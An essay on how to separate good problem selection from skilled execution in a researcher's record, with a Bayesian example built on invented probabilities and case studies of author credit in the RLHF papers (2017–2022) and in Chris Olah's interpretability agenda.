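# Telling good choice of problems from skilled execution in a research record

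## What the two skills are and why a record mixes them

Good research takes at least two skills. Problem selection is deciding which research question or agenda to work on, and doing it well means choosing a question that matters and that the available methods can answer. Execution is carrying out the chosen project well, which includes writing the code, running the experiments, analysing the results and writing the paper, all in reasonable time.

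A researcher may be good at choosing problems, at executing, or at both, and the difference matters to anyone judging them from outside. A team with more good questions than people to work on them mostly wants execution. A funder about to pay someone for two years of unsupervised work is relying on that person's choice of problems. The team and the funder usually start from the same evidence, a list of papers, but each paper reflects both skills, along with help from a supervisor and an employer, and some luck. The issue comes up a lot in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, where career guides sort jobs by which of the two skills they mainly need.

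Researchers also talk about research taste, but they mean different things by it. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), uses the term in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) to mean, roughly, problem selection. *Research Taste*, by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, defines it more loosely as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. This is a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment discussion happens. Some people who supervise alignment projects use the term more broadly still, for every open-ended judgement call, such as which odd result deserves a follow-up, which experiment would separate two explanations, and which finding the paper should lead with. In *Two rules for good research taste*, a machine-learning researcher describes taste as "entangled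 with, but distinct from" the practical knowledge of how to run projects and write papers, and sees it in daily decisions such as what to measure and when to give up on an approach.

The wide sense of research taste is more useful for reading a record. It treats problem selection as one part of taste, and it can describe a common kind of researcher, someone with excellent judgement about experiments whose judgement about what to study has never been tested.

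### Four levels of choice

A researcher makes choices at four levels: the agenda, the project, the approach and the next experiment. For example, a researcher might want to know when a language model outputs an answer that conflicts with information stored inside it. That is an agenda, a family of related questions that could fill several years. A project within it might test whether one particular model does this when a user insists on a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. The approach could be to train a small classifier on the model's internal activity, or to compare only its answers across hundreds of reworded prompts. For the next experiment, the researcher could collect more data or first check whether the classifier is only picking up sentence length.

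Few people control all four. A professor or team lead often sets the agenda and proposes the project, a student works out the approach, and whoever runs the experiments picks the next one. So almost everyone who has written an empirical paper has made lower-level choices, such as which experiment to run next, but only some have set an agenda.

The levels also differ in how long a researcher waits to learn whether a choice was good. An experiment can show this within hours or days. Olah points out that a project often takes months to test, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year on their project ideas. At four months per project, a researcher needs five years to finish fifteen, whereas running one informative experiment per working day gives fifteen results in three weeks. An agenda may provide such feedback only once or twice in a decade. This difference is the main reason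 to expect people to learn project choice slowly and agenda choice most slowly of all. It also means that a researcher with five good years behind them may have had a lot of practice at one kind of choice and almost none at another.

Olah suggests exercises to make up for the shortage of feedback. A researcher can list research ideas, have a mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ones they still disagree on. They can also watch what happens when other people try an idea they once had, ask researchers how they pick problems, read the history of science for cases where someone saw a direction that their contemporaries ignored, and examine where their own community's taste has recently been wrong. Each exercise gives worse feedback than doing the project, but far more of it. Olah presents the list as a rough note and claims only that such things helped him and the occasional person he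 mentored or managed, so it is better evidence that feedback is scarce than that the exercises work.

Choices at the lower levels also compound, which makes a record harder to interpret. Suppose a theorem takes four steps to prove, and at each step the researcher has to guess the right move. Someone who guesses right 80% of the time gets through all four steps on 41% of attempts, while someone who guesses right 60% of the time gets through on 13%. On average, the better guesser needs about two and a half attempts and the other nearly eight. This calculation is simplified, since people learn from dead ends and don't start over each time, but the direction is right. It also fits something doctoral students often report, that a supervisor who is no better at the technical work can be much quicker to see which approach will work. Because the finished proof is the same either way, the difference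 looks from outside like speed, which normally counts as execution.

There is some evidence that researchers can at least rate the levels separately. To build a benchmark, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals and recruited safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5 on three axes: overall, high-level and approach. The raters also ranked the proposals in each set of three and reported how confident they were. Agreement on this sort of material is hard to get, and Anthropic kept only the comparisons where agreement was high. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it filters out disagreements that matter here. If safety researchers often disagree about which proposal is better, then "chooses well" partly means "chooses as the judge would have chosen", at least until results come in.

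### How researchers describe the division of labour

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, made the distinction a matter of job descriptions. Shah (2021), in *FAQ*, told people entering the field that most of them would become either a research lead or a "research helper", who carries out projects that leads propose. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a guide from 2022 that copies most of its account of the roles from Shah, has the wording that stuck: research lead and research contributor. Employers expect leads to add value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, and contributors to add it mainly by executing projects quickly. For empirical work the guide asks of a lead strong research taste, strong knowledge of alignment and machine learning, and moderate programming. It asks of a contributor strong programming, with moderate taste and moderate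 knowledge of alignment. (MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, sorts people differently, into Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers.)

Shah cautions that nobody can fully separate the two activities, so leads still need some skill in executing, and contributors still need some skill in choosing how to move a project forward. In terms of the four levels, employers hire contributors to execute at the project level, but contributors also choose approaches and experiments every day. A lead who cannot get anything to run will have no results by which anyone could judge the choice of project.

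Job titles give limited help in telling who chooses problems and who carries out the work. According to the guide, DeepMind marked the difference with the titles Research Scientist and Research Engineer, while OpenAI and Anthropic called everyone a Member of Technical Staff. DeepMind's engineers could still lead projects if they persuaded their manager and collaborators, but the company didn't expect them to. A doctorate isn't conclusive either. DeepMind required one for scientists, and most people who end up choosing projects have one, but the guide also counted ten people without doctorates, as of April 2022, whose work fitted the research-lead description and who seemed clearly worth funding. These details describe hiring in 2022, and the guide already described the boundary between the two roles as dissolving at Anthropic and OpenAI.

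The agenda-setter ranks above the ordinary research lead and chooses a direction that other researchers then work on. The guide treats this role as the one to aim for if one can, says the bar is high, and gives Olah and Paul Christiano as examples of people who met it.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, ranks the ability to choose the right problems above raw technical skill in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020), advice he first wrote in 2017 for OpenAI's fellows. He also sees no shame in working on ideas that other people suggest, because ideas are plentiful and the skill lies in deciding which to pursue. So a researcher can choose problems well without inventing them. If a supervisor suggests six problems and a student picks the one that pays off, the student has exercised problem selection, but the resulting paper will look exactly like one where the supervisor picked.

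In physics, *Principles of Effective Research* (Nielsen, 2004) draws a related contrast between problem-solvers and problem-creators, though everyone does some of both. Problem-solvers work intensively on well-posed technical problems, often ones that the whole community already knows. Problem-creators may write technically simple papers that ask a new question or put an old one in a new way. Nielsen remarks that colleagues can recognise at once that someone has solved a hard problem, while the value of a good question may take years to appear. He thinks most people overrate difficulty as a sign of importance. His counterexamples are the scanning tunnelling microscope, whose basic idea had been around for years before its inventors built one on a small budget, and the questions by which David Deutsch and Richard Feynman opened up quantum computing. If he is right, a reader who scores a young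 researcher's papers by how hard they look will tend to notice skilled execution and miss early signs of good problem selection. Nielsen argues from experience, without data, but the mechanism is plausible.

The best-known argument for taking problem selection seriously comes from Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Labs. In *You and Your Research* (1986), he argued that people who do not work on important problems are unlikely to do important work. For Hamming, a problem is important when there is a reasonable way to attack it, so he did not count time travel, teleportation or antigravity. By this definition, choosing well depends partly on what the researcher is able to do, and the same question can be a good choice for one person and a poor one for another.

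Hamming said that great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. He reserved Friday afternoons, about a tenth of his working time, for large questions such as how computers would change science. He also noticed that colleagues who worked with their office doors shut got more done in the short term, but ten years later seemed to be working on slightly the wrong thing. He admitted that he could not prove which way the causation ran.

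Hamming's most famous story is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. He began eating lunch with the Bell Labs chemists and asked them what the important problems in their field were, then which of those they were working on, and finally, if the answer was none, why they were at Bell Labs. They stopped welcoming him. That autumn one of them, Dave McCall, told him that the question had bothered him all summer but that he had not changed his research. McCall went on to head his department and join the National Academy of Engineering, while Hamming never heard of the others again. Since McCall had not changed his research, a switch to better problems cannot explain the difference. Hamming also conceded a larger gap in his evidence, which was that he had talked to people who had done great work but had never dared to ask those who had not.

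Another of Hamming's stories shows how closely the two skills can mix in one piece of work. Someone talked him into using an early digital computer to solve a problem that the best analog machines could not handle. He was getting the answer by a crude method when he realized that the real task was to show, beyond argument, that a digital machine could beat an analog one at the kind of problem analog machines were used for. He reworked the solution into an elegant general method, which gave the same numerical results and carried his name for years. In a personnel file, this would appear as a problem that someone else set and Hamming solved, but the valuable part was his decision about what problem he was solving.

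### What goes into a list of papers besides the candidate

Besides the two skills, a mentor contributes the most to a research record, especially early on. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* advises students to pick a project that interests their supervisor, because they will get more feedback, and warns that pursuing their own ideas at that stage is risky. Olah also suggests helping with someone else's project to get practical experience in a new area. This advice is sound, but people who follow it spend their first several papers answering somebody else's question. Admissions standards also encourage this. The guide puts the rough bar for a top-20 machine-learning doctorate at a first-author workshop paper plus a conference paper as about third author, and the quickest way to get those is to execute well on a project that an experienced person has already judged promising.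 First authorship in machine learning also reflects execution, since it usually goes to whoever did most of the work. Some papers state what each author contributed, but a list of titles leaves that out.

Mentored papers still reflect some of the student's choices. Students choose their mentors, at least to some degree, and joining a group with good problems is a decision about what to work on. Some also quietly steer the project. Mentors can also be wrong. When Olah published his exercises, the researcher Christian Szegedy replied that most of his mistakes had come from listening to the criticism of mentors he respected. Olah saw a lot of truth in this and warned about survivorship bias. A whole community can also lead a researcher in a bad direction. The researcher behind *Two rules for good research taste* spent years mastering Bayesian machine learning, a family of methods that track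 uncertainty with probability distributions, and worked through essentially every idea in the field before concluding that it would never work for neural networks. By that account, the execution was thorough but the direction was wrong, and experienced people nearby had not said so.

Institutions also supply problems, and Bell Labs did so deliberately. Gilliam (2023), in *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*, reports that its basic researchers (between 7% and 18% of the staff, depending on the year) had no boss in the usual sense and could explore for a while, but their work had to bear on the telephone business. The one firm rule was that they could not refuse a request for help from the applied side, and those requests repeatedly became research questions. Another tenth of the staff were systems engineers, whose job was to connect the new science with the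 existing network, which they had to know down to which parts wore out and what repairs cost. Jim Fisk, a manager there, estimated that out of a thousand scientific problems a hundred might be interesting and one or two truly rewarding. He wanted an atmosphere in which picking those one or two would be each researcher's own responsibility and also "essentially automatic".

John Pierce, who arrived in 1936, is one example. His managers told him to do research on vacuum tubes and then left him alone, which he later described as close to cruel and unusual punishment. He found his problems by talking to colleagues, who needed better tubes for amplifiers, and then the war made radar urgent. He called this osmosis. Pierce chose his own topics in a sense, but he was surrounded by people who knew exactly what they needed. Gilliam, who wants new research organisations to hire systems engineers, has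 an interest in making this system look decisive, and the account rests largely on Jon Gertner's history of the laboratory and on interviews with people who had flourished there. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that a Bell Labs record shows how someone would choose problems elsewhere.

The career of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is the closest thing to a test that separates the two skills. Once the theory had made him famous, the laboratory let him do as he liked, and Gilliam thought he achieved little compared with the years when applied colleagues were pulling him into their problems. Hamming noticed the same decline and blamed fame, which he thought made it hard to go back to the small problems from which large ones grow. Neither thought Shannon had become less able. They attributed the decline to which problems reached him or which he was willing to take up.

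Hamming argued that luck alone can't explain success, because Einstein and Shannon each did several different good things and luck does not usually strike the same person that often. He said that the particular thing a person does is luck, but that they do something is not. This is a strong argument against pure luck, but a weaker one about which skill repeated, because the same mentor or institution may have contributed each time. Someone with ten good papers from one laboratory could have chosen ten good problems, or just chosen a good laboratory. Hamming himself worked on coding theory while sharing an office with Shannon, who was then working on information theory, and he remarked that the ideas were in the atmosphere.

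A publication record also leaves out the projects that never became papers. Olah reckons that a researcher who brainstorms seriously will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one tried, and failed projects are less likely to be published. Those failures are where a poor choice of problem would show most clearly. Without them, a reader sees the successes but not the number of attempts. A list of four successful papers might belong to someone who chose well four times out of four, or to someone who tried twenty projects and dropped sixteen.

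### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a hiring committee starts at even odds that a candidate chooses problems well. To update on evidence, it multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the candidate chooses well than if they don't. The probabilities here are made up.

Suppose a committee starts with a 50% estimate that a candidate can choose good problems. The candidate has five strong papers, all with one mentor, who set the question each time. Those papers may be excellent evidence of execution. But if the committee thinks such papers are equally likely whether or not the candidate can choose problems, its estimate stays at 50%, and ten more of the same kind would not change it.

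The candidate also has one strong project on a question that nobody else set, which counts as one piece of evidence of independence. Suppose a good chooser produces a strong result from such a project with probability 0.3 and anyone else with probability 0.1. The result is three times as likely from a good chooser, so the odds that the candidate is one go from 1:1 to 3:1. This one paper raises the estimate from 50% to 75%, which the other five could not do. A second strong self-chosen project, on a fresh question, would take the odds to 9:1, or 90%. Hamming's point about repetition applies fully here, because the candidate made a new choice each time.

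Mentored papers give some evidence of good choice if good choosers pick better mentors. Suppose each mentored paper has probability 0.9 for a good chooser and 0.8 otherwise. Starting from even odds, counting five such papers separately gives odds of about 1.8:1 that the candidate is a good chooser, or a probability of 64%. But if the candidate chose a mentor once and all five papers followed from that decision, the committee should count the choice only once, which gives an estimate of 53%.

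Unpublished failures lower the probability that a candidate is a good chooser. Each self-chosen project has a 0.7 probability of failing for a good chooser and 0.9 for anyone else, so each failure multiplies the odds by 7/9. After one visible success, a single hidden failure lowers the estimate from 75% to 70%, two lower it to 64%, and four lower it to 52%, close to the initial 50%. Five bring it just below 50%, even though the publication list is the same. The number of abandoned projects affects this estimate most, and a committee can ask about it in an interview.

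The 0.3 and 0.1 also assume that the candidate executes competently. If weak execution halves both, to 0.15 and 0.05, a success still triples the odds. But the committee learns less from a failure, because the project might well have failed whatever its merits. Starting from even odds, one failed project lowers the estimate to 47%, compared with 44% for a competent executor. The five mentored papers are useful here after all, because they show whether the candidate executes competently.

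## Learning from human feedback: one idea carried out by several teams

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train an AI system when nobody can write down a formula that scores success. People compare the system's outputs and pick the better one. Researchers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those picks, and then train the system to score highly on it. Between 2017 and 2022, four overlapping teams took this idea from simulated robots to the language models that OpenAI offered its customers. The four papers have different first authors, and Paul Christiano is the only person on all of them. He was writing about the idea before there were any results, so this line of work has dated evidence that the idea came first, which most research records lack.

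### The four papers and their credits

In 2017 the main doubt was whether people could give enough feedback at a reasonable cost. In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal, which can take thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone can pay a person to watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors watch pairs of clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and choose between them. A reward model gave each clip a total score. For scores A and B, the predicted probability that a person would prefer the first clip was e^A / (e^A + e^B), so a clip that scored one point higher had a predicted 73% chance of being preferred.

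With about 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched those that learned from the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, agents learned a good deal on most, but the one that learned Qbert from human choices never got past the first level. The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took them less than an hour. An Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labelling at the US minimum wage.

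Christiano, then at OpenAI, is the first author, and Dario Amodei, also at OpenAI, is the last. The others, in order, are Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg. Leike, Martic and Legg worked at DeepMind. Neither the main text nor the acknowledgements state who did what. The closest the paper comes is a remark that "an author" judged the clips for two of the robotics tasks because time was short. The companies' announcements don't help much. DeepMind (2017) described an ongoing collaboration and listed three people from each company, its own staff first. Amodei, Christiano and Ray announced the work for OpenAI in *learning from human preferences*, although Alex Ray is not an author of the paper.

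Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They started from a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 and asked people to choose the best of four outputs. To discourage the model from drifting away from the original, they maximised r − β log(π/ρ), where r is the reward model's score, π and ρ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to the text, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. With 5,000 comparisons the model learned to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

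Summarising went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the text. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the first three sentences of the text. Unreliable labels were part of the problem. When choosing among four summaries, the researchers agreed with their hired labelers 46% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

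Daniel Ziegler and Nisan Stiennon are listed first on this paper, as equal contributors, and Geoffrey Irving is listed last. Christiano is seventh of eight but is the corresponding author.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the part of the 2019 work that had disappointed. They gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, commented regularly on their work, and sent out comparisons in large batches instead of a continuous stream. When choosing between two summaries, labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). The team also used larger models. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned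 to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The project took thousands of hours of labeling, and the reinforcement learning for the largest model used about 320 GPU-days. The question had hardly changed since 2019, so most of this advance came from execution.

A footnote in this paper gives more detail about credit than the 2017 and 2019 papers do. The project belonged to OpenAI's Reflection team, and Christiano, who is listed last, led the team. Ryan Lowe and Chelsea Voss worked on it full-time for most of its duration. The team randomized the order of the first four names, which are Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Jeffrey Wu and Ziegler. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks Irving for guidance on earlier iterations.

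Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a broad mix of requests from OpenAI's customers. Forty contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, to imitate them. Contractors then ranked outputs, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings and used reinforcement learning to make the language model score higher on it. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, and the team recovered much of the loss by mixing some of the original training objective back in. Ouyang and colleagues present this work as the 2019 and 2020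 methodology applied to a wider range of tasks.

The paper has twenty authors, and a footnote marks nine of them as primary: Ouyang, Wu, Xu Jiang, Diogo Almeida, Carroll Wainwright, Pamela Mishkin, Christiano, Leike and Lowe. Ouyang is listed first and Lowe last. Lowe and Leike were the team leads. Christiano, listed eighteenth, is a primary author even though he had already left for the Alignment Research Center. The authors also thank other colleagues for helping to shape the research direction.

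Researchers are still developing the method. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind algorithm that updates the reward and language models as human choices arrive and needs far less data.

| Paper | First author | Last author | Stated roles | Christiano's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Christiano | Amodei | None in the main text or acknowledgements | 1st of 6 |
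| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Ziegler, equal with Stiennon | Irving | Equal contribution; Christiano for correspondence | 7th of 8 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Stiennon, by random order among four | Christiano | Christiano team lead; Lowe and Voss full-time for most of the project | 9th of 9 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Ouyang | Lowe | Nine primary authors; Lowe and Leike team leads | 18th of 20 |

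OpenAI researchers sometimes gave much fuller credits. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, and its contribution statement lists who did each part of the work. Brown, Ziegler, Wu and others built the large models and the training infrastructure, while Girish Sastry and Amanda Askell ran the human evaluations. The statement also credits people for some of the choices behind the work. Alec Radford suggested tasks and was the first to demonstrate few-shot learning in language models, and Ilya Sutskever was an early advocate of scaling up this kind of model. None of the footnotes on the four feedback papers is as detailed.

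### Proposals from before 2017

The best evidence about who chose the problem is an essay that predates the papers. Christiano's retrospective, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), links to the essay as his first post on the subject and dates it to 2015. Arbital's *Efficient feedback* is an unsigned, undated copy. Christiano imagined a system that answers questions in ordinary language while a person rates each answer. Rating every answer would cost too much, so he proposed training an evaluator to predict the ratings and using it to train the system, with both learning at the same time. He wasn't sure whether people should score answers or compare them, but saw an advantage in comparisons because the standard can rise as the system improves. He also wanted people to focus on the most informative cases.

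The 2017 paper has all of these elements: a reward model that learns alongside the agent, comparisons instead of scores, and a rule for picking which clips to show people. The rule picked the clips on which several versions of the reward model disagreed most. Some details turned out differently. The 2017 team chose comparisons mainly because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, and on some tasks the rule for picking clips made performance worse. Nothing close to the question-answering system in Christiano's running example appeared in this series until 2022.

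Kumar (2016), in the Future of Life Institute page *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, lists a recommended grant of $50,000 to Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, for a project called "Counterfactual Human Oversight". An undated essay, *human in the counterfactual loop*, describes the idea behind the name, in which a system predicts what feedback a person would give if consulted and acts on the prediction. In slides from January 2017, five months before the paper came out, Christiano (2017) called producing a reward function the key challenge. He listed learning from an expert's feedback as one option for the first step of a longer scheme, in which the expert and a weak agent would then work together to find better decisions than either could alone.

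These proposals are stronger evidence than anything Christiano could have written later, because he wrote them before he knew whether the idea would work. They are strong evidence that he chose the general problem of learning from scarce human judgement and had the outline of an approach, but weaker evidence about the 2017 project itself.

He did not invent the approach. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014, and they cited experiments with human trainers going back to 2009. They said the new part was the scale. Picking the idea worth pursuing from those already available is still problem selection in Schulman's sense.

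Other people on the paper had been thinking along similar lines. Leike co-wrote a 2016 paper about agents that can observe their rewards only by accepting a penalty. Amodei and Christiano both co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which the 2017 team cited for the worry that an AI system's objective may differ from what people want. Of these, only *Efficient feedback* sets out the method, but Leike and Amodei probably needed little persuading that the problem mattered.

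A further difficulty is that anyone who publishes enough proposals will get some right. In the same essay Christiano suggested training models to explain their own behaviour, but none of the four papers did that or took up the counterfactual part of the oversight project. Still, a reader of his old essays can roughly count the ideas that went nowhere, whereas the previous section's committee had to guess how many projects a candidate had abandoned.

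### Christiano's reasons, six years on

The retrospective gives reasons that the papers only hint at. Christiano thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge its actions by how well they expect things to turn out, and to train it on those judgements. He expected a basic version of this to run into trouble, because people can't always tell what an action will lead to, and a system might behave well right up to a failure that comes too fast to correct. The remedies he had in mind also relied on human judgement, which most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought was too expensive to be practical. He worked on the basic version partly to remove that objection and get others working on the remedies. The 2017 cost figures, $25 of computing against $36 of labelling, address the same objection.

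Christiano also credits others with several choices that the author lists do not show. He had considered starting with simulated feedback, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him to use real people straight away. In 2017 he built a language-model prototype with Radford's help, but it did not look good enough to scale up. Irving, who arrived that year and was surer than Christiano that language was the right place to work, built up the team behind the 2019 paper. Christiano took charge when Irving moved to DeepMind. Lowe later led the work of putting the method into production, and Leike became head of Christiano's team after Christiano returned to theoretical work in early 2021.

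Christiano was answering critics who thought that RLHF had sped up dangerous AI, so he had an interest in showing that he had chosen well. But he gives much of the credit to others, and his account matches the papers where they overlap. The 2020 team thanked Irving for guidance on earlier iterations and named Christiano as team lead, and a footnote in the 2022 paper lists Lowe and Leike as the people in charge. The 2017 paper doesn't confirm Amodei's advice, but the team did run experiments with both simulated and real feedback, as one would expect if Christiano's account is right.

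How much the choice mattered depends on what would have happened without it. In the discussion under his post, Christiano argued that somebody would have developed RLHF before long, and that Schulman's team at OpenAI would probably have done it or something equally good. One critic replied that the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up its own version was Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. If Christiano is right, his choice mainly made RLHF available sooner. He defends it on those grounds, arguing that it let people start earlier on the next step. By his own account he misjudged that step, having expected methods in which AI systems help people make judgments to become interesting with models roughly a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

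### Where the authors went next

Later work helps to distinguish between co-authors, and Leike is the clearest example. In 2017 he was second author, with no stated role. The next year, still at DeepMind, he was first author of a research agenda built on the same idea, with Martic and Legg again as co-authors. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback as a research direction for alignment in general. This makes it much more likely that Leike cared about the problem itself and had not just helped with somebody else's experiment. However, the agenda is weaker evidence than a proposal from 2015 would be, because by 2018 the basic method had been shown to work.

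Christiano left just as the work was turning into a product. Filan (2021), who interviewed him that year, introduced him as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, working on ways to align future machine-learning systems with human interests. The move fits the reasons he later gave, since he had always described RLHF as a first step. The four papers could not have shown this, and a reader who knew only them might take him for a specialist in training models on human preferences.

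For others, the later record mostly adds evidence of skilled execution. Brown, fourth author in 2019, was later first author of the GPT-3 paper. Wu and Ziegler both worked on GPT-3's models and infrastructure. Wu kept working on human feedback through 2022, and Ziegler was later first author on the injury classifier at Redwood Research, an alignment organisation. These projects show that all three could do demanding work on more than one topic, but they were again large team efforts, so we can't tell from them who picked the topics.

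### Did the first author choose the problem?

The first author listed on a paper is not always the person who chose its problem. For the 2017 paper the two roughly match, though the evidence for this is in the older essays. For the 2019 paper, Christiano had been planning a language-model version since 2017 and Irving had built the team, while Ziegler and Stiennon, going by the equal-contribution note, did the largest share of the work. For the 2020 paper, the order of four people was drawn at random, so Stiennon's first position is no evidence of who chose the problem. In 2022, Ouyang is listed first in a group of nine primary authors, and two other people are named as team leads.

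The last author would have been a better guess, since that person had a leading role in all four papers. Amodei managed Christiano in 2017, Irving built the 2019 team, Christiano led the 2020 team, and Lowe was joint lead in 2022. But four papers by overlapping groups, mostly from one company, are too few to support a rule about author order. Leading a team also doesn't always mean choosing its problem. In 2017 the topic came from Christiano's earlier writing, and Amodei's known contribution was to the approach.

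The papers don't show who made most of the choices below the level of the agenda. They don't establish whether the DeepMind group had the same project in mind before the collaboration began, who picked writing style and summarising as the test tasks in 2019, or who worked out that the labelling had gone wrong and how to fix it. The 2022 decision to train on the full range of customers' requests could have come from Lowe, Leike, one of the people who did the experiments, or colleagues thanked only in the acknowledgements. A hiring committee considering Ziegler, Stiennon, Ouyang or Wu would most want evidence about these choices, and the quickest way to get it would be to ask the people who led the teams.

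## Interpretability: an agenda kept across employers and the engineers who built it

Christiano moved on from RLHF once it worked, but Chris Olah has worked for more than ten years, at three employers, on the single question of what the parts of a trained neural network compute and how they combine to produce its behaviour. Several of his group's papers include contribution statements far more detailed than the footnotes on the feedback papers, so a reader can often see who had an idea and who built the tools to test it.

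### One question under three employers

In June 2015 Alexander Mordvintsev, Olah and Mike Tyka published *Inceptionism* on Google's research blog. They gradually changed an image to make a chosen part of an image-recognition network respond more strongly. The resulting pictures roughly showed what that part had learned to detect. At Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group, Olah was first author of two longer articles. *Feature Visualization* (2017) refined the method and applied it to single neurons, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) combined it with other tools to follow how a network reached a decision about one image.

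Olah then moved to OpenAI. In *Zoom In* (2020), he and his colleagues there proposed that networks represent features, such as a curve at a certain angle, as directions in their internal activity. They also proposed that the weights connect features into small circuits that a person can read, and that similar features and circuits turn up in different networks. The article opened a series called the Circuits thread in *Distill*, an online journal Olah had helped found. One finding in the series was that curve-detecting neurons excite each other when one's curve would continue the other's.

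Olah co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and set up its interpretability team, which turned from image models to language models. The team's website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes the new work as building heavily on the *Distill* series. A course page from Bau Lab, a university interpretability group, also traces the work back to that series.

Olah kept working on interpretability when he changed employers. This is good evidence that he chose the topic, since he would probably have dropped it if an employer had assigned it. He also wasn't following a crowd. In The Inside View's 2023 interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda recalled "one tiny subfield led by this one dude" and thought that a newcomer could become one of its top researchers within a year.

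Someone who has spent three years learning to read neurons has good reason to spend a fourth, because changing topics means starting over. Employers may also have hired Olah for this skill, in which case his second and third jobs followed from his first choice of topic. Some of his colleagues moved too. Shan Carter, for example, co-authored work with him at Google, at OpenAI on Circuits, and later at Anthropic. Olah was a founder of Anthropic, so he had less need to persuade others to let him keep his topic there. I would therefore count his work at the three employers as one choice of agenda that he renewed twice, with more reason each time.

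Persistence also doesn't show that a choice was good, since the researcher who spent years on Bayesian machine learning was persistent too. Evidence that a choice was good has to come from results and from whether other people found the direction worth following.

The move to language models was a new choice within the agenda. The team found neurons much harder to interpret in language models than in image models. They had made more early progress on attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, so they concentrated on those. This choice passes Hamming's test for an important problem.

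### Who did what in 2021, 2022 and 2026

The team's first paper on language models was *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021). *Toy Models of Superposition* followed in 2022, and the third paper in the table, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in July 2026. The table gives the roles as the authors themselves describe them.

| | 2021 framework | 2022 toy models | 2026 global workspace |
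|---|---|---|---|
| First and last author | Elhage, Olah | Elhage, Olah | Gurnee, Lindsey |
| Starting idea | Olah | Olah | Gurnee and Lindsey |
| Theory | Elhage, Olsson, Nanda and Olah together | All authors, thirteen of them by name | Gurnee and Lindsey made the link to conscious access |
| Experiments | Olah and Nanda, building on work by Elhage and Olsson | Elhage, Olah, Schiefer and Wattenberg, among others | Gurnee and Lindsey ran the early ones |
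| Infrastructure | Elhage, with Brown, McCandlish and Olah | No separate credit | Piotrowski, Pearce, Gurnee, Thompson and Abrahams |
| Project leadership | Olah | Not stated | Lindsey supervised |

Nelson Elhage is first author on the first two papers, so people cite both as "Elhage et al.", but the authors credit Olah, who is listed last, with the foundational ideas of the 2021 framework and with suggesting the 2022 toy model. In the 2026 paper, the first and last authors share credit for the starting idea.

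The 2021 paper is about transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Its best-known finding is the induction head, which the authors credit Olah with discovering. In Nanda's example, a text has mentioned "Neel Nanda" several times and the model reaches "Neel" again. An induction head looks back to the word that followed "Neel" last time and makes "Nanda" more likely. This takes two steps, because a head that looks back can't tell which words are next to each other. An earlier head first attaches a record of the previous word to each word. The induction head then searches for the word whose record is "Neel". The team found this in a model with two layers, and Nanda told The Inside View that he had since seen such heads in models of up to 70 billion parameters. That is good evidence that the team was right to study tiny models first.

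Other people's credits in this paper also include ideas. Elhage found neurons that seemed to manage the model's memory, which helped the team see its main internal pathway as a communication channel. Catherine Olsson characterised dozens of neurons and attention heads. Nanda improved the group's thinking about how attention heads work together. The authors caution that these are only examples and that they can't disentangle all the contributions to the framework. If they couldn't separate the contributions a few months later, a hiring committee shouldn't expect to do it from the author list.

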